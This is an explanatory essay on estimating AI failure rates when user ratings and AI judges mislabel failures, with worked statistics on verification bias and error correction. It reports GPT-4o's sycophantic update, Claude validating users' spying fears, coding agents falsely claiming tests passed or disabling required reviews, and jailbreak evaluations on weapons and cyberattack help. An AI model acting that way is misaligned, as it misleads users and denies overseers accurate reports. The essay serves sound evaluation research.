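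Ratings alone are not enough to work out how the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users compare. If 1,000 replies draw 20 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down, half of the users could have been satisfied, with 4% of the satisfied and 6% of the dissatisfied responding. The same counts could also mean that 90% were satisfied, with response rates of about 2% and 30%. Morandi and Viswanathan simulated sparse feedback on a public dataset, using GPT-4's scores as the ground truth. The raw average was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their correction reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points when they supplied rough outside information about response rates, but the error was 22 to 33 points without it.

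Even a perfect correction of this kind would not change the second probability. Morandi and Viswanathan define a good reply as one that a person would rate as satisfactory, so their method estimates how all users would have rated replies, whether or not those ratings would have been right.

Nam and colleagues looked for opinions in developers' follow-up messages. A language model found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of messages, 13 times as many as had ratings. Two of the researchers labelled 50 messages per category by hand, and the model matched their final labels in 75% of cases. However, the method needs a second message, and about a third of conversations had only one, so it would miss a developer who gave up after one useless reply. Nam and colleagues also warn that a user may be happy with an answer that is subtly wrong.

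### Fewer complaints, more failures

Suppose a company replaces its model with one whose failures flatter users more. A typical failure of the old model might be an arithmetic error, while the new model might agree with a bad business plan. Users flag 3% of the old model's failures, 0.5% of the new model's, and 0.1% of good replies from either model.

| Per 100,000 replies | Old model | New model |
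|---|---|---|
| Failures | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Failures that users flag | 60 | 20 |
| Good replies that users flag | 98 | 96 |
| Total flags | 158 | 116 |

Complaints fall by 27% even though failures double. Both models have the same false positive rate, so the reversal comes entirely from the difference in sensitivity, which is a case of differential misclassification.

A smaller difference in sensitivity would also mislead. Complaints would fall if users flagged less than 1.55% of the new model's failures, about half the old share. If they still flagged 3%, complaints would rise to 216, an increase of only 37%, because most of the original 158 flags were false alarms.

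A sensitivity of 0.5% could arise in two ways. Users might rate the new failures as often as the old ones but give a thumbs-up to 90% of those they rate. With the response rates above, the share of positive ratings would then rise from 92.3% to 94.5%, so the new model would look better on that measure too. Alternatively, users might judge the new failures as harshly as the old ones but rate fewer than 1% of them.

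The remedy depends on which of these is happening. Suppose the company persuaded every user to rate every reply, and users kept the same opinions. If harsh users had been staying silent, complaints would rise from 6,100 to 7,200. If users like the flattery, complaints would still fall, from 6,100 to 5,200.

### Which errors users notice

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), a representative survey of 1,503 people in the United States, found that awareness of AI mistakes was high and that many respondents said they check what AI tells them. But people who check may still miss errors. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) concludes from students' own accounts that subtle errors such as flawed reasoning go unnoticed because finding them takes expertise. These accounts can't measure how many errors the students missed.

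Measuring how well user ratings and complaints identify failures requires a reference label. In *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025), two human raters checked 64 AI feedback messages on students' physics solutions and found errors in 13, but only two students mentioned an error in their written comments. In a comparison of 36 cases, students who received correct feedback rated its correctness at 4.3 out of 5 on average, and those who received incorrect feedback rated it at 4.0. The difference was not significant (p = 0.28), but with only nine students in the incorrect-feedback group, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

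Users may also notice an error and still prefer the wrong answer to an unexplained refusal. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions each, with AI answers that were true, false or refusals. The researchers had deliberately generated the false answers and checked them against known correct ones, so the reference labels are reliable. Participants rated true answers about 0.8 points more accurate than false ones on a five-point scale. Yet they were much more satisfied with false answers (about 3.0) than with unexplained refusals (about 1.2).

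Explaining a refusal raised satisfaction with it to 1.9 when refusals were rare. People who saw two explained refusals were still slightly less satisfied over the whole session (3.21) than people who saw none (3.38), although they saw eight false answers instead of nine. They also saw one fewer true answer, which accounts for part of the gap. But average satisfaction would have fallen even if both refusals had replaced false answers, because people rated explained refusals 1.9 and false answers 3.0.

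If these ratings carried over to a live service, a model that learned to admit ignorance would draw more complaints while giving fewer false answers. Nahar and colleagues' experiment may exaggerate how much people dislike refusals, because the participants had not asked the questions themselves and had no stake in the answers. Someone asking about a drug dose might value a refusal more than they did.

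Many complaints also describe problems that would not affect other users who asked the same question. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used a language model to find critical remarks in real conversations. A second model classified 48% of these remarks as applying to anyone who asked the same question. The rest included cases like a user who asks for a pasta recipe and only later says that it should be vegan. A human annotator reviewed 165 of these classifications and judged 86% of them correct. If every critical remark were counted as a failure that affects everyone, about half would therefore be false alarms.

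### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI had used user ratings both to train the model and to decide whether to release the update. During training, it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the signals that rewarded the model. It then ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version, and looked at their ratings, their choices between pairs of replies and how much they used ChatGPT. The results were good, and although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, OpenAI trusted the users' response and released the update.

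OpenAI wrote that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". That is a claim about precision, and it can be true even if users flag almost none of the failures.

Training a model on user ratings can also make the ratings less sensitive to its failures. The training discourages failures that users rate poorly but not the ones they overlook or enjoy, so users don't flag a growing share of the failures that remain. An A/B test that relies on the same ratings will then miss many of these remaining failures.

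OpenAI published no failure or complaint rates, so nobody outside the company can say how inaccurate the ratings were. Its early assessment was that several changes, including the use of thumbs data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Ratings collected later could catch advice that users come to regret, but they would still miss beliefs that users never learn are false.

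### Ratings of disempowering conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, compared users' ratings with a separate label for harm. It examined conversations with Claude for three kinds of reply: those that could distort a user's beliefs, those that make moral judgements on the user's behalf, and those that take over personal decisions. In one type of conversation, Claude repeatedly told users that they were right to think people were spying on them. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of reply.

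The researchers applied these labels to 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. About 80% of ratings were positive overall. For each of the three patterns, the share was higher among conversations labelled moderate or severe.

Ratings were also above average when the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. They were well below average when the conversation showed that a user had acted on the advice or adopted a judgement against their own values, and users in those conversations often expressed regret. This fits the idea that users give low ratings only for harms they recognise. The result for moral judgements is weaker because the researchers had found no clear examples to check that classifier against.

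To check the main classifier, a person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, for the three patterns and four related factors such as emotional attachment. Claude's label matched the person's exactly in 74% of the 350 cases and was within one level in 96%. Even an error of one level can matter, because confusing "mild" with "moderate" changes whether a conversation is flagged.

A cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations that seemed irrelevant. In a test on 5,000 rated conversations, it wrongly removed about 12% of those that the full classifier would have labelled moderate or severe for at least one of the three patterns. It kept 22% of the rated conversations and 7% of ordinary traffic from December 2025. Users therefore seem more likely to rate the personal conversations the study examines, although the two samples come from different periods.

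The definitions may explain part of the high approval. The classifier's instructions treat a user's objections as a reason to lower the severity of a distorted belief, and the screening instructions list correcting the AI as a sign of healthy use. A user who objects is probably more likely to give a thumbs-down and less likely to have the conversation flagged. Flags and positive ratings would then be somewhat associated even if users didn't like the harmful replies. A label based only on what Claude wrote would be a better test of whether users like them.

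As in the example of falling complaints, negative ratings fell from 24.3% of all ratings in October 2024 to 16.3% a year later, while the share of rated conversations with disempowering patterns rose. But Claude may have become better at ordinary tasks such as programming, which would reduce complaints about them and leave personal conversations as a larger share of the ratings. Sharma and colleagues add that the mix of users giving feedback may have changed. The ratings cannot show whether disempowering conversations became more common across all use.

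### Choosing between two replies

Companies also show users or paid raters two replies and ask which is better. Let w be the share of comparisons that model A should win according to a careful reference judgement, and suppose raters flip a random fraction e of the choices. A wins the comparisons that it deserves to win and the raters leave alone, plus those that it deserves to lose and the raters flip:

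$$w_{obs} = (1-e)w + e(1-w) = e + (1-2e)w$$

If A should win 70% of comparisons but raters choose the wrong winner in a quarter of them, A's recorded win rate is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.70, or 60%. Raters would have this 25% error rate if half of them always chose correctly and the other half chose at random, since random choices are wrong half the time.

This is the formula for the apparent failure rate with sensitivity and specificity both equal to 1 − e. The errors cancel at a win rate of 50%, so random flips move every other win rate towards 50% without changing which model is ahead, as long as e is below one half. At e = 0.25 the lead over 50% is half as large, so the company needs about four times as many comparisons to detect it.

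If flips are random and independent, the company can estimate e by showing the same pairs to two raters and measuring how often they agree. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − e)² + e², or 62.5% when e is 0.25. If the raters share a bias, this estimate of e will be too low.

Shared biases can also reverse the result. Suppose A should win 700 of 1,000 comparisons, but B writes longer replies and raters tend to favour length. They wrongly give B 240 of the comparisons that A should win, and wrongly give A only 10 of those that B should win. The raters have made 250 mistakes, as many as in the random case, but A now wins only 470 comparisons and appears to be the worse model.

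Error rates can also vary between groups of raters. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, people with a low need for definite answers rated true statements 0.93 points more accurate than false ones, compared with 0.72 points for people with a high need. If one group of raters picks the worse response in 5% of comparisons and another does so in 40%, a model that should win 70% of comparisons will win 68% with the first group and 54% with the second. If the first group's share of the raters then falls from 80% to 20%, the measured win rate will fall from about 65% to 57% with no change in either model.

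Replacing human raters with a preference model does not remove these biases. Such a model is trained to predict which reply people will prefer, and developers use its scores to train chatbots. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies. They generated 32 replies to each prompt and used the model to pick the best from samples of increasing size. The chosen replies were disempowering about as often as the replies overall, so for this kind of failure the model behaved much like a judge with a J of zero.

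The reference labels in that test are open to dispute. In one published example, both replies tell a tired user to eat before finishing a report, and the one labelled acceptable adds that the user knows their own situation best. The researchers also found that their grader sometimes gave different labels to replies with no apparent difference, which would partly hide any real effect.

### What users can catch

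Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that users' feedback contains information that models lack. They took real replies that users had criticised and asked two models to revise them, with and without seeing the feedback. The larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, fixed 70% of the problems without the feedback and 89% with it. The smaller model, Qwen3-8B, fixed 26% without it and 53% with it.

The researchers then selected pairs in which only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which reply was better. It chose the fixed reply in 34% of the larger model's pairs and 54% of the smaller model's. It could also declare a tie, so it did not choose the unfixed reply in every remaining pair.

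These figures depend on another automated label for whether each revision had fixed the problem. This label agreed poorly with human annotators on the real conversations (kappa 0.24), but much better (0.81) in a second experiment, where the researchers had planted the errors. In that experiment, the judge chose the fixed reply in 55% of the larger model's pairs and 81% of the smaller model's. This is stronger evidence that a model judge can overlook a correction, though the feedback was simulated. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that Gemini 3 Flash was a less accurate judge on problems it could not fix without help. User complaints are useful partly because people and models tend to miss different errors.

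Users also run into failures that nobody thought to test for. When OpenAI decided to release the GPT-4o update, none of the tests it relied on measured sycophancy. The rollout began on a Thursday, and by Sunday OpenAI could clearly see the problem from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. OpenAI does not say how much of this evidence came from users. Since ratings had looked good in the A/B test, written complaints may have been more informative than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

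Complaints can reveal a sudden change even when they miss nearly all failures, as long as users' habits stay the same. Suppose the old model in the earlier example gives 100,000 replies a day. Users flag 158 of them on an average day, and the count typically varies by about 13 by chance. If a faulty update raises the failure rate from 2% to 6%, the count rises to 274, which the company would notice the same day. A rise to 2.5% adds only about 15 flags a day and would take roughly a week to distinguish from chance.

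A change in how often users respond can trigger a false alarm. If the company makes the rating buttons more prominent and users rate twice as many replies, flags double to 316 with no change in the model. Tracking positive ratings as well helps to distinguish this from the faulty update. With the response rates used earlier, the new buttons would double thumbs-up ratings from about 1,900 a day to 3,800, while the faulty update would leave them almost unchanged.

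The flattering model gets fewer thumbs-down and more thumbs-up than the model it replaces, so neither count would show a problem. To find its failures, someone has to review replies that no user flagged.

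## Measuring the labelling errors with a validation substudy

A validation substudy measures how often a judge is wrong by collecting reference labels for a sample of the cases it judged. Machine-learning papers often call this sample a calibration set. Researchers define the failure, sample the cases, have people label them without seeing the judge's verdicts, and compare the two sets of labels. A mistake at any of these steps can make the judge look much better than it is.

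### Defining the failure and labelling blind

The definition has to cover awkward cases before labelling starts. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, could get leading models to help with weapons or cyberattacks. It counted a jailbreak as successful only if the response gave specific, usable guidance towards what the attacker had asked for. That included responses that opened with a refusal and then supplied the instructions, but not a working page for stealing passwords when the attacker had asked for a script to overload a website. Five labellers tried the rules on the same ten responses, discussed their disagreements and revised the instructions before labelling the rest.

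*A Coin Flip for Safety* used a looser definition, under which instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. A judge might match one definition well and the other badly, so its error rates apply only to the definition used for the reference labels.

Labellers who see the judge's verdict tend to adopt it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), people labelled 200 quotes from conversations about COVID-19 in New York by theme. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. GPT-4's labels had an average F1 score of 0.47 when compared with those of people who worked alone (F1 combines precision and sensitivity, and a perfect score is 1). The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.79 when compared with those of people who had seen them as suggestions first. People working alone found the theme "basing decisions on data"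 in 4 quotes, while people who saw the suggestions found it in 19. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the effect, and the suggestions didn't save any time.

The themes were open to interpretation and the labellers were not experts, so specialists labelling clear-cut failures would probably be harder to sway. Some of the changes may also have been improvements, because a suggestion can point out something the labeller overlooked. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels what a text reveals about its speaker, keeps this benefit without losing the independent label by having annotators record their own answer before they see the model's. The model's answers then revealed some cases they had missed, such as an Italian speaker who complained that something didn't look vegetarian. Keeping both answers also shows how often people change their minds, as the reviewer of the OWASP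 incidents did several hundred times. The first answer is the one to use for measuring the judge, unless someone who can't see the judge's verdict settles the disagreements.

### Three ways to draw the sample

The judge in the two-by-two table flagged 650 of 10,000 conversations and caught 160 of the 200 failures. Suppose its developer doesn't know how many failures there are and can afford reference labels for only 500 conversations. As *Common misconceptions about validation studies* (2020) explains, how the developer selects those conversations determines which error rates the developer can validly estimate, and how precisely.

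| Sampling plan | Gives directly | Needs weighting |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Sensitivity, specificity, precision | Nothing |
| By the judge's label | Precision | Sensitivity, specificity |
| By the reference label | Sensitivity, specificity | Precision |

Random sampling is the simplest plan, but it yields few failures when they are rare. The 500 conversations would contain about 10 failures, of which the judge would catch about 8. The 95% interval for sensitivity would then run from 49% to 94%, so the judge could be poor or excellent. The interval for specificity would be much narrower, roughly 93% to 97%, because the sample would contain about 490 non-failures.

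Sampling by the reference label means collecting known failures and known non-failures, then checking how the judge labels each. With 250 of each, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points either way for sensitivity and 3 for specificity. The developer would have to recalculate precision using the real failure rate, as with any balanced benchmark.

Known failures that resemble the unknown ones are hard to find. Failures that come from user complaints or an earlier judge's flags have already been noticed once, so the judge being tested will probably detect them more easily than the rest. Medical researchers have a similar problem when they test a diagnostic rule on people already known to be sick or healthy. *Design Characteristics Influence Performance of Clinical Prediction Rules in Validation* found that, of the design weaknesses it examined, this one was associated with the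 largest overestimates of performance. About 19% of the validation studies it reviewed used this design.

Sampling by the judge's label is often the most practical plan, because the judge has already labelled every case. It also causes the most trouble when researchers forget to weight the results.

### Verification bias

If reviewers read only the flagged conversations, they cannot find failures that the judge missed, so the judge's sensitivity in the sample will be 100% whatever its true value. Epidemiologists call this verification bias, because the judge's verdict influenced which cases received a reference label. The human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* cover only flagged replies, so they have this limitation.

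Including some unflagged cases does not remove the bias by itself. Suppose the developer reviews 250 flagged conversations and 250 unflagged ones. On average, the flagged group will contain about 62 failures and the unflagged group about one. The judge will appear to have flagged 62 of 63 failures, a sensitivity of 98%, when the true figure is 80%. Its specificity will appear to be 57% instead of 95%, because the sample contains far too many false alarms.

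The developer can correct the estimates by weighting each reviewed conversation by the number of conversations it represents. The developer reviewed 250 of the 650 flagged conversations, so each represents 2.6. It also reviewed 250 of the 9,350 unflagged conversations, so each of those represents 37.4. The 62 failures that the judge caught therefore represent about 161, and the one it missed represents about 37. Estimated sensitivity is 161/198, or 81%. The same weights bring estimated specificity back to 95%.

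In symbols, let $N_1$ and $N_0$ be the numbers of flagged and unflagged cases, $a$ the share of reviewed flagged cases that are failures, and $b$ the share of reviewed unflagged cases that are failures. Then

$$Se = \frac{N_1 a}{N_1 a + N_0 b} \qquad Sp = \frac{N_0(1-b)}{N_0(1-b) + N_1(1-a)}$$

Begg and Greenes published this correction for medical tests in 1983. Tenenbein had described a related two-stage design in 1970. Researchers apply a cheap, error-prone label to a large sample and an accurate label to a random part of it, then combine both sets of labels to estimate the true rate.

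Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms*. A program searches 1,100 patient records for a disease and flags 100. Doctors check 50 flagged and 50 unflagged records, and find 49 cases in the first group and 3 in the second. Sensitivity in the checked records is 94%. Scaled up to all 1,100 records, those results imply 98 flagged cases and 60 missed ones, so the corrected sensitivity is 62%. This kind of error, called verification bias, has been common in medicine. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major journals.

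Weighting works only if the reviewed cases are typical of their group. If the developer picks unflagged conversations because users complained about them, that sample will contain too many failures, and the weights will multiply the excess. Reviewers should also apply the same standard to both groups. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal results had the standard reference test. For the other 74, researchers relied on the absence of later signs of disease. A developer who sends flagged conversations to experts and skims the rest has a similar problem, because skimming will miss some of the failures that the judge missed.

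Even a correctly weighted estimate can be unstable. In the developer's sample, the estimate of 81% depends on a single missed failure. There is about a one in three chance that the 250 unflagged conversations contain none, which would make the estimate 100%. With two missed failures it would be 68%, and with three, 59%. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found this problem in published research. A study of a cervical cancer test had reported 100% sensitivity after correction because it had found no missed cases. A single missed case would have lowered the estimate to 70%.

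### Sample sizes for rare failures

The error rate can be above zero even when a sample contains no errors. If the judge's false positive rate is $f$, the chance that it flags none of $n$ non-failures is $(1-f)^n$. This chance falls to 5% when $f$ is about $3/n$, a shortcut known as the rule of three. With no false positives among 300 reviewed non-failures, the false positive rate could still be about 1%.

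A false positive rate of 1% matters little for a model that fails 20% of the time, but if the model fails only 0.15% of the time, most of the recorded failures would be false positives. To show that false positives inflate the 0.15% rate by no more than a tenth, reviewers would need to check 20,000 non-failures and find no false positives.

Measuring specificity takes far fewer reviews if reviewers check flagged cases instead of random non-failures. In the earlier example of a million users, 0.15% of whom had a dangerous conversation, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity flagged 2,349 users. If reviewers check 300 of them at random, they will find about 43% are false alarms, give or take 6 percentage points. Since the judge flagged 0.235% of all users, its false positive rate is between about 0.09% and 0.11%. Checking 300 random non-failures would give a range about fifty times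 as wide.

Sensitivity is harder to measure. The judge in this example missed 150 of the 997,651 unflagged users, so a random sample of 300 unflagged users would very likely include none of the 150. By the rule of three, finding none would still be consistent with nearly 10,000 missed users, so sensitivity could be anywhere between 12% and 100%.

Reviewers can find more missed failures by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose that 350 of the 9,350 unflagged conversations in the smaller example scored just below the judge's threshold, and that they contain 30 of the 40 missed failures. Reviewing 150 of these 350 conversations would find about 13 misses, compared with about one in a random sample of 250 unflagged conversations. The developer would still need to sample the other 9,000 and weight each group separately, because the remaining misses may be of a kind that the judge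 always scores low. *Optimal multiwave validation of secondary use data with outcome and exposure misclassification* tests a two-wave design in which researchers review half the sample, then use what they learn about the errors to decide where to draw the other half.

Researchers can also estimate a judge's sensitivity by planting failures. If the judge catches 90 of 100 planted failures, the interval for its sensitivity is about 83% to 94%, however rare such failures are in real traffic. That interval applies only to failures like the planted ones, which may be easier to spot than real ones.

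A small substudy also limits how much a larger main sample can help. *Decision-theoretic recruitment and validation planning for depression surveys* calculates how many people a survey must invite to estimate how common depression is with an error-prone questionnaire. Uncertainty about specificity accounted for 97% of the uncertainty due to the questionnaire's error rates. With the existing validation data, the margin of error could never fall below 2.9 percentage points, no matter how many people took part. Reaching a margin of 2 points required 83,583 invitations with 2,500 people in the validation sample for specificity, and 15,705 invitations with 5,000.

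### The AI Security Leaderboard's 600 labels

Timm and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to score each response on how fully it complied, how relevant it was, and how much of a checklist of harmful details it contained. A jailbreak counted as successful only if the response passed all three tests. The team then labelled 600 responses by hand to check this automated judge. The judge agreed with the final human labels on 89.0% of them, missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks (58 of 246), and wrongly flagged 2.3% of unsuccessful ones (8 of 354).

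The 600 responses come from two sampling plans. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the researchers drew 400 responses, about half of which the judge had flagged. For Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which jailbreaks rarely defeated, they drew 100 random responses each. They calculated the published error rates from raw counts in the combined sample, without reweighting, so verification bias may affect the rates.

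The counts allow a rough correction. For Grok and Gemini together, 188 of the 194 flagged responses were successful jailbreaks, but so were 58 of the 206 unflagged ones. The judge's error rates for these two models depend on how many of all their responses it flags:

| Share of all responses flagged | Successful jailbreaks missed | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23% | 4.1% |
| 20% | 54% | 1.1% |
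| 10% | 72% | 0.5% |

The published miss rate is about right if the judge flags half of all responses to jailbreak attempts on these models. If the judge flags only a tenth, it misses almost three quarters of successful jailbreaks. A full correction would weight each model and type of harm separately, because the researchers balanced the sample across these too. The random responses from Claude and GPT-5.5 contained no successful jailbreaks, so adding them left the miss rate unchanged but lowered the false positive rate from 3.9% to 2.3%.

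After the first round of labelling, reviewers rechecked the 84 responses on which the judge and the human label disagreed. They saw only the request and the response, which makes their decisions more credible. They changed 18 labels, raising agreement from 86% to 89%. But nobody rechecked the 516 responses on which the judge and the human had agreed, so the review could only improve the judge's score. If reviewers had also reversed 3% of those labels, they would have created about 15 new disagreements and cancelled most of the gain.

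The missed successes matter because the leaderboard counts "universal" jailbreaks, which must succeed on at least 75% of the requests in a domain such as chemistry. If the judge misses 23.6% of successes, a jailbreak needs a true success rate of about 98% to reach that threshold. In biology, the judge missed a third of the successes in the sample. At that rate, even a jailbreak that always worked would score only 67% on average, and random search indeed found no universal biology jailbreaks for any of the four main models. But expert-designed jailbreaks passed the threshold in biology ten times against Grok 4.3, so the judge must miss far fewer successes for some jailbreaks than for others.

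Timm and colleagues acknowledge the high miss rate but argue that it does not affect comparisons between models. The similar miss rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%) support this for those two. There is no evidence either way for Claude and GPT, because their sample contained no successful jailbreaks from which to estimate a miss rate. The large gap between the two pairs of models is still probably real. Human reviewers found no successful jailbreaks that the judge had missed in the 200 random responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, while 28% of the unflagged responses from Grok and Gemini were successful jailbreaks.

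### Re-examining only the severe flags

Another 2026 validation focused on false alarms. Researchers used Claude Opus 5 to judge 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. They were looking for agents that overstated their success, for example by claiming that tests they never ran had passed, or that evaded oversight, for example by switching off a required review. Severe overstatement appeared in 1.8% of sessions and severe evasion in 1.9%.

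The researchers refined the judge's instructions by checking severe flags in 100 random sessions and comparing its verdicts with a small set of human labels. They then gave every severe flag to a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote the strongest case that the behaviour was absent and decided whether to overturn the flag. People reviewed the disagreements and revised the instructions again.

This is a sensible way to reduce false alarms. When only about 2% of sessions have a severe flag, a false positive rate of 1% would account for half of the flags, and checking the flags takes much less work than checking thousands of ordinary sessions. But checking only the flags cannot find severe cases that the judge missed or labelled as mild. At a rate of 1.9%, the judge would have flagged about 160 of 8,600 sessions. If 1% of the remaining 8,440 also contained a severe case, there would be 84 more,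 and the true rate would be about 2.8%. If so, people reading 300 of the unflagged sessions would find about three such cases.

The check also cannot remove false alarms among the milder flags, because the second model does not review them. It may add misses by overturning correct flags, especially since the second model is instructed to look for reasons to overturn flags. As with AISI's cheating rates, the published figures are therefore lower bounds only if the remaining false alarms do not outnumber the misses.

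A second model may also share the first one's mistakes, so its agreement can't replace human labels. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one safety judge correctly labelled 54% of all the replies in a balanced test, but only 17% of those that the other three judges had all got wrong. Sometimes the judges agreed almost unanimously on a label that contradicted the human one. The judges were older, weaker models and the replies were deliberately difficult, so these figures don't show how often Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol share an error.

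The sessions are not independent. A single user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules that agents could break. If the judge misreads one of those rules, it may repeat the mistake in dozens of sessions. A margin of error that assumes independence would therefore be too narrow, so a substudy should sample many users and cluster its confidence intervals by user.

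### Using error rates from one setting in another

Reference labels are expensive, so developers often want to reuse error rates measured on another model, in another language or in an earlier year. Precision is the least suitable measure to reuse because, as Bhasin and colleagues warn, it depends on how common the condition is. The example judge's precision of 25% would fall to 7% on a model that fails 0.5% of the time. Its sensitivity and specificity would stay the same, because sensitivity is calculated only from failures and specificity only from non-failures.

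A judge's sensitivity and specificity can change when the kinds of failures or non-failures change. The leaderboard's judge missed 11% of successful jailbreaks about cyberattacks and 33% of those about biology. If another model's failures were divided equally between the two, the judge's sensitivity would be about 78%. If nine in ten were about biology, it would be 69%. Developers can account for this by reporting sensitivity for each type of failure and weighting the figures by the new model's mix.

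Differences in style are harder to allow for. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the style of the outputs in a dataset could raise a safety judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points. If a new model's style lowered a judge's sensitivity from 80% to 56%, and the judge raised no false alarms, the measured failure rate would fall by 30% even if the true rate had not changed.

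The safest source of error rates is a random sample of the cases the developer wants to measure. *Regression calibration for time-to-event outcomes* describes it as plausible that error estimates carry over when the validation sample is a random part of the main study. If the sample comes from elsewhere, *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* requires the patients in it to be exchangeable with those in the study, meaning that the labelling errors should follow the same pattern in both groups. The leaderboard's headline results cover Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, but only Gemini was in the validation sample. Applying Grok 4.3's error rates to Grok 4.5 may be reasonable, since the developer, judge and definition are the same, but a few dozen labelled responses from Grok 4.5 would test that assumption.

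Such a check can detect only large changes. Suppose a judge catches 80% of failures in English, and a developer wants to know whether it does as well in Hindi. With 50 failures in each language, the developer would have a good chance of detecting a difference only if sensitivity in Hindi were about 25 points lower. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 70%, the developer would need about 290 failures in each language. If the small check finds no significant difference, the developer shouldn't assume that the English error rates apply to Hindi. Using the Hindi estimate with its wide interval is safer until there are more Hindi labels.

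## Correcting a failure rate for known labelling errors

A developer who has estimated a judge's sensitivity and specificity can use them to estimate the true failure rate from the apparent one. The arithmetic is short, but the corrected rate can be less accurate than the apparent rate, usually because the judge's error rates come from too few reference labels or from a different model.

### The Rogan–Gladen estimate

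A judge with false positive rate 1 − Sp turns a true failure rate θ into an apparent rate p = (1 − Sp) + Jθ. Solving for θ gives

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p - (1 - Sp)}{J} = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

The numerator subtracts the false alarms the judge would raise even if the model never failed. Each percentage point of true failure adds only J percentage points to the apparent rate, so dividing by J restores the original scale. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), and epidemiologists named it after them. The correction fails when J is zero, because a judge that flags failures and non-failures equally often provides no information about the number of failures.

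Suppose a judge flags 500 of 10,000 conversations, an apparent rate of 5%. In a substudy with 50 failures and 150 non-failures, its estimated sensitivity is 0.80 and its estimated specificity is 0.97. The corrected rate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{0.05 + 0.97 - 1}{0.80 + 0.97 - 1} = \frac{0.02}{0.77} \approx 2.6\%$$

The correction roughly halves the failure rate, but the corrected rate depends on very few labelling errors. A specificity of 0.97 means four or five false alarms among 150 non-failures. Four would give a corrected rate of 3.0%, and five would give 2.2%.

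### Uncertainty in the corrected rate

The apparent rate, the sensitivity and the specificity are all estimates, and differentiating the formula shows how much an error in each one changes the corrected rate. If the apparent rate is one point too high, the corrected rate is 1/J points too high, or 1.3 points in the example. If specificity is one point too high, the corrected rate is (1 − θ)/J points too high, which is also about 1.3. But if sensitivity is one point too high, the corrected rate is only θ/J points too low, or 0.03 points.

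When the main sample and the substudy are independent, the variance of the corrected rate is the sum of the three variances, each multiplied by the square of its effect:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\frac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \hat\theta^2\,\frac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}\right]$$

Here n is the number of cases in the main sample, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of non-failures and failures in the substudy.

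| Source of uncertainty | Cases | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent rate | 10,000 | 2.5% |
| Specificity | 150 | 96.4% |
| Sensitivity | 50 | 1.1% |

The standard error is 1.8 percentage points, so a simple 95% interval runs from −0.9% to 6.1%. This interval includes both zero and the uncorrected rate of 5%.

Judging a million conversations instead of 10,000 would leave the margin at about 3.5 points either way, because specificity would be just as uncertain. Having 1,500 non-failures in the substudy would reduce the margin to 1.3 points, and having about 3,200 would reduce it to one point. Redistributing the existing 200 labels by a rule that Lee and colleagues derived, which would assign about 176 of them to non-failures, would reduce the margin only from 3.5 to 3.3 points.

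The simple interval can include impossible rates, and it treats specificity as certain if the substudy contains no false alarms. Lee and colleagues use an adjusted interval that Lang and Reiczigel developed for animal diseases. The method adds one imaginary correct label and one imaginary error to each half of the substudy, and about two imaginary flagged cases and two imaginary unflagged cases to the main sample. It also moves the centre of the interval slightly and cuts the interval off at 0% and 100%. For the example, the adjusted interval is 0% to 5.7%.

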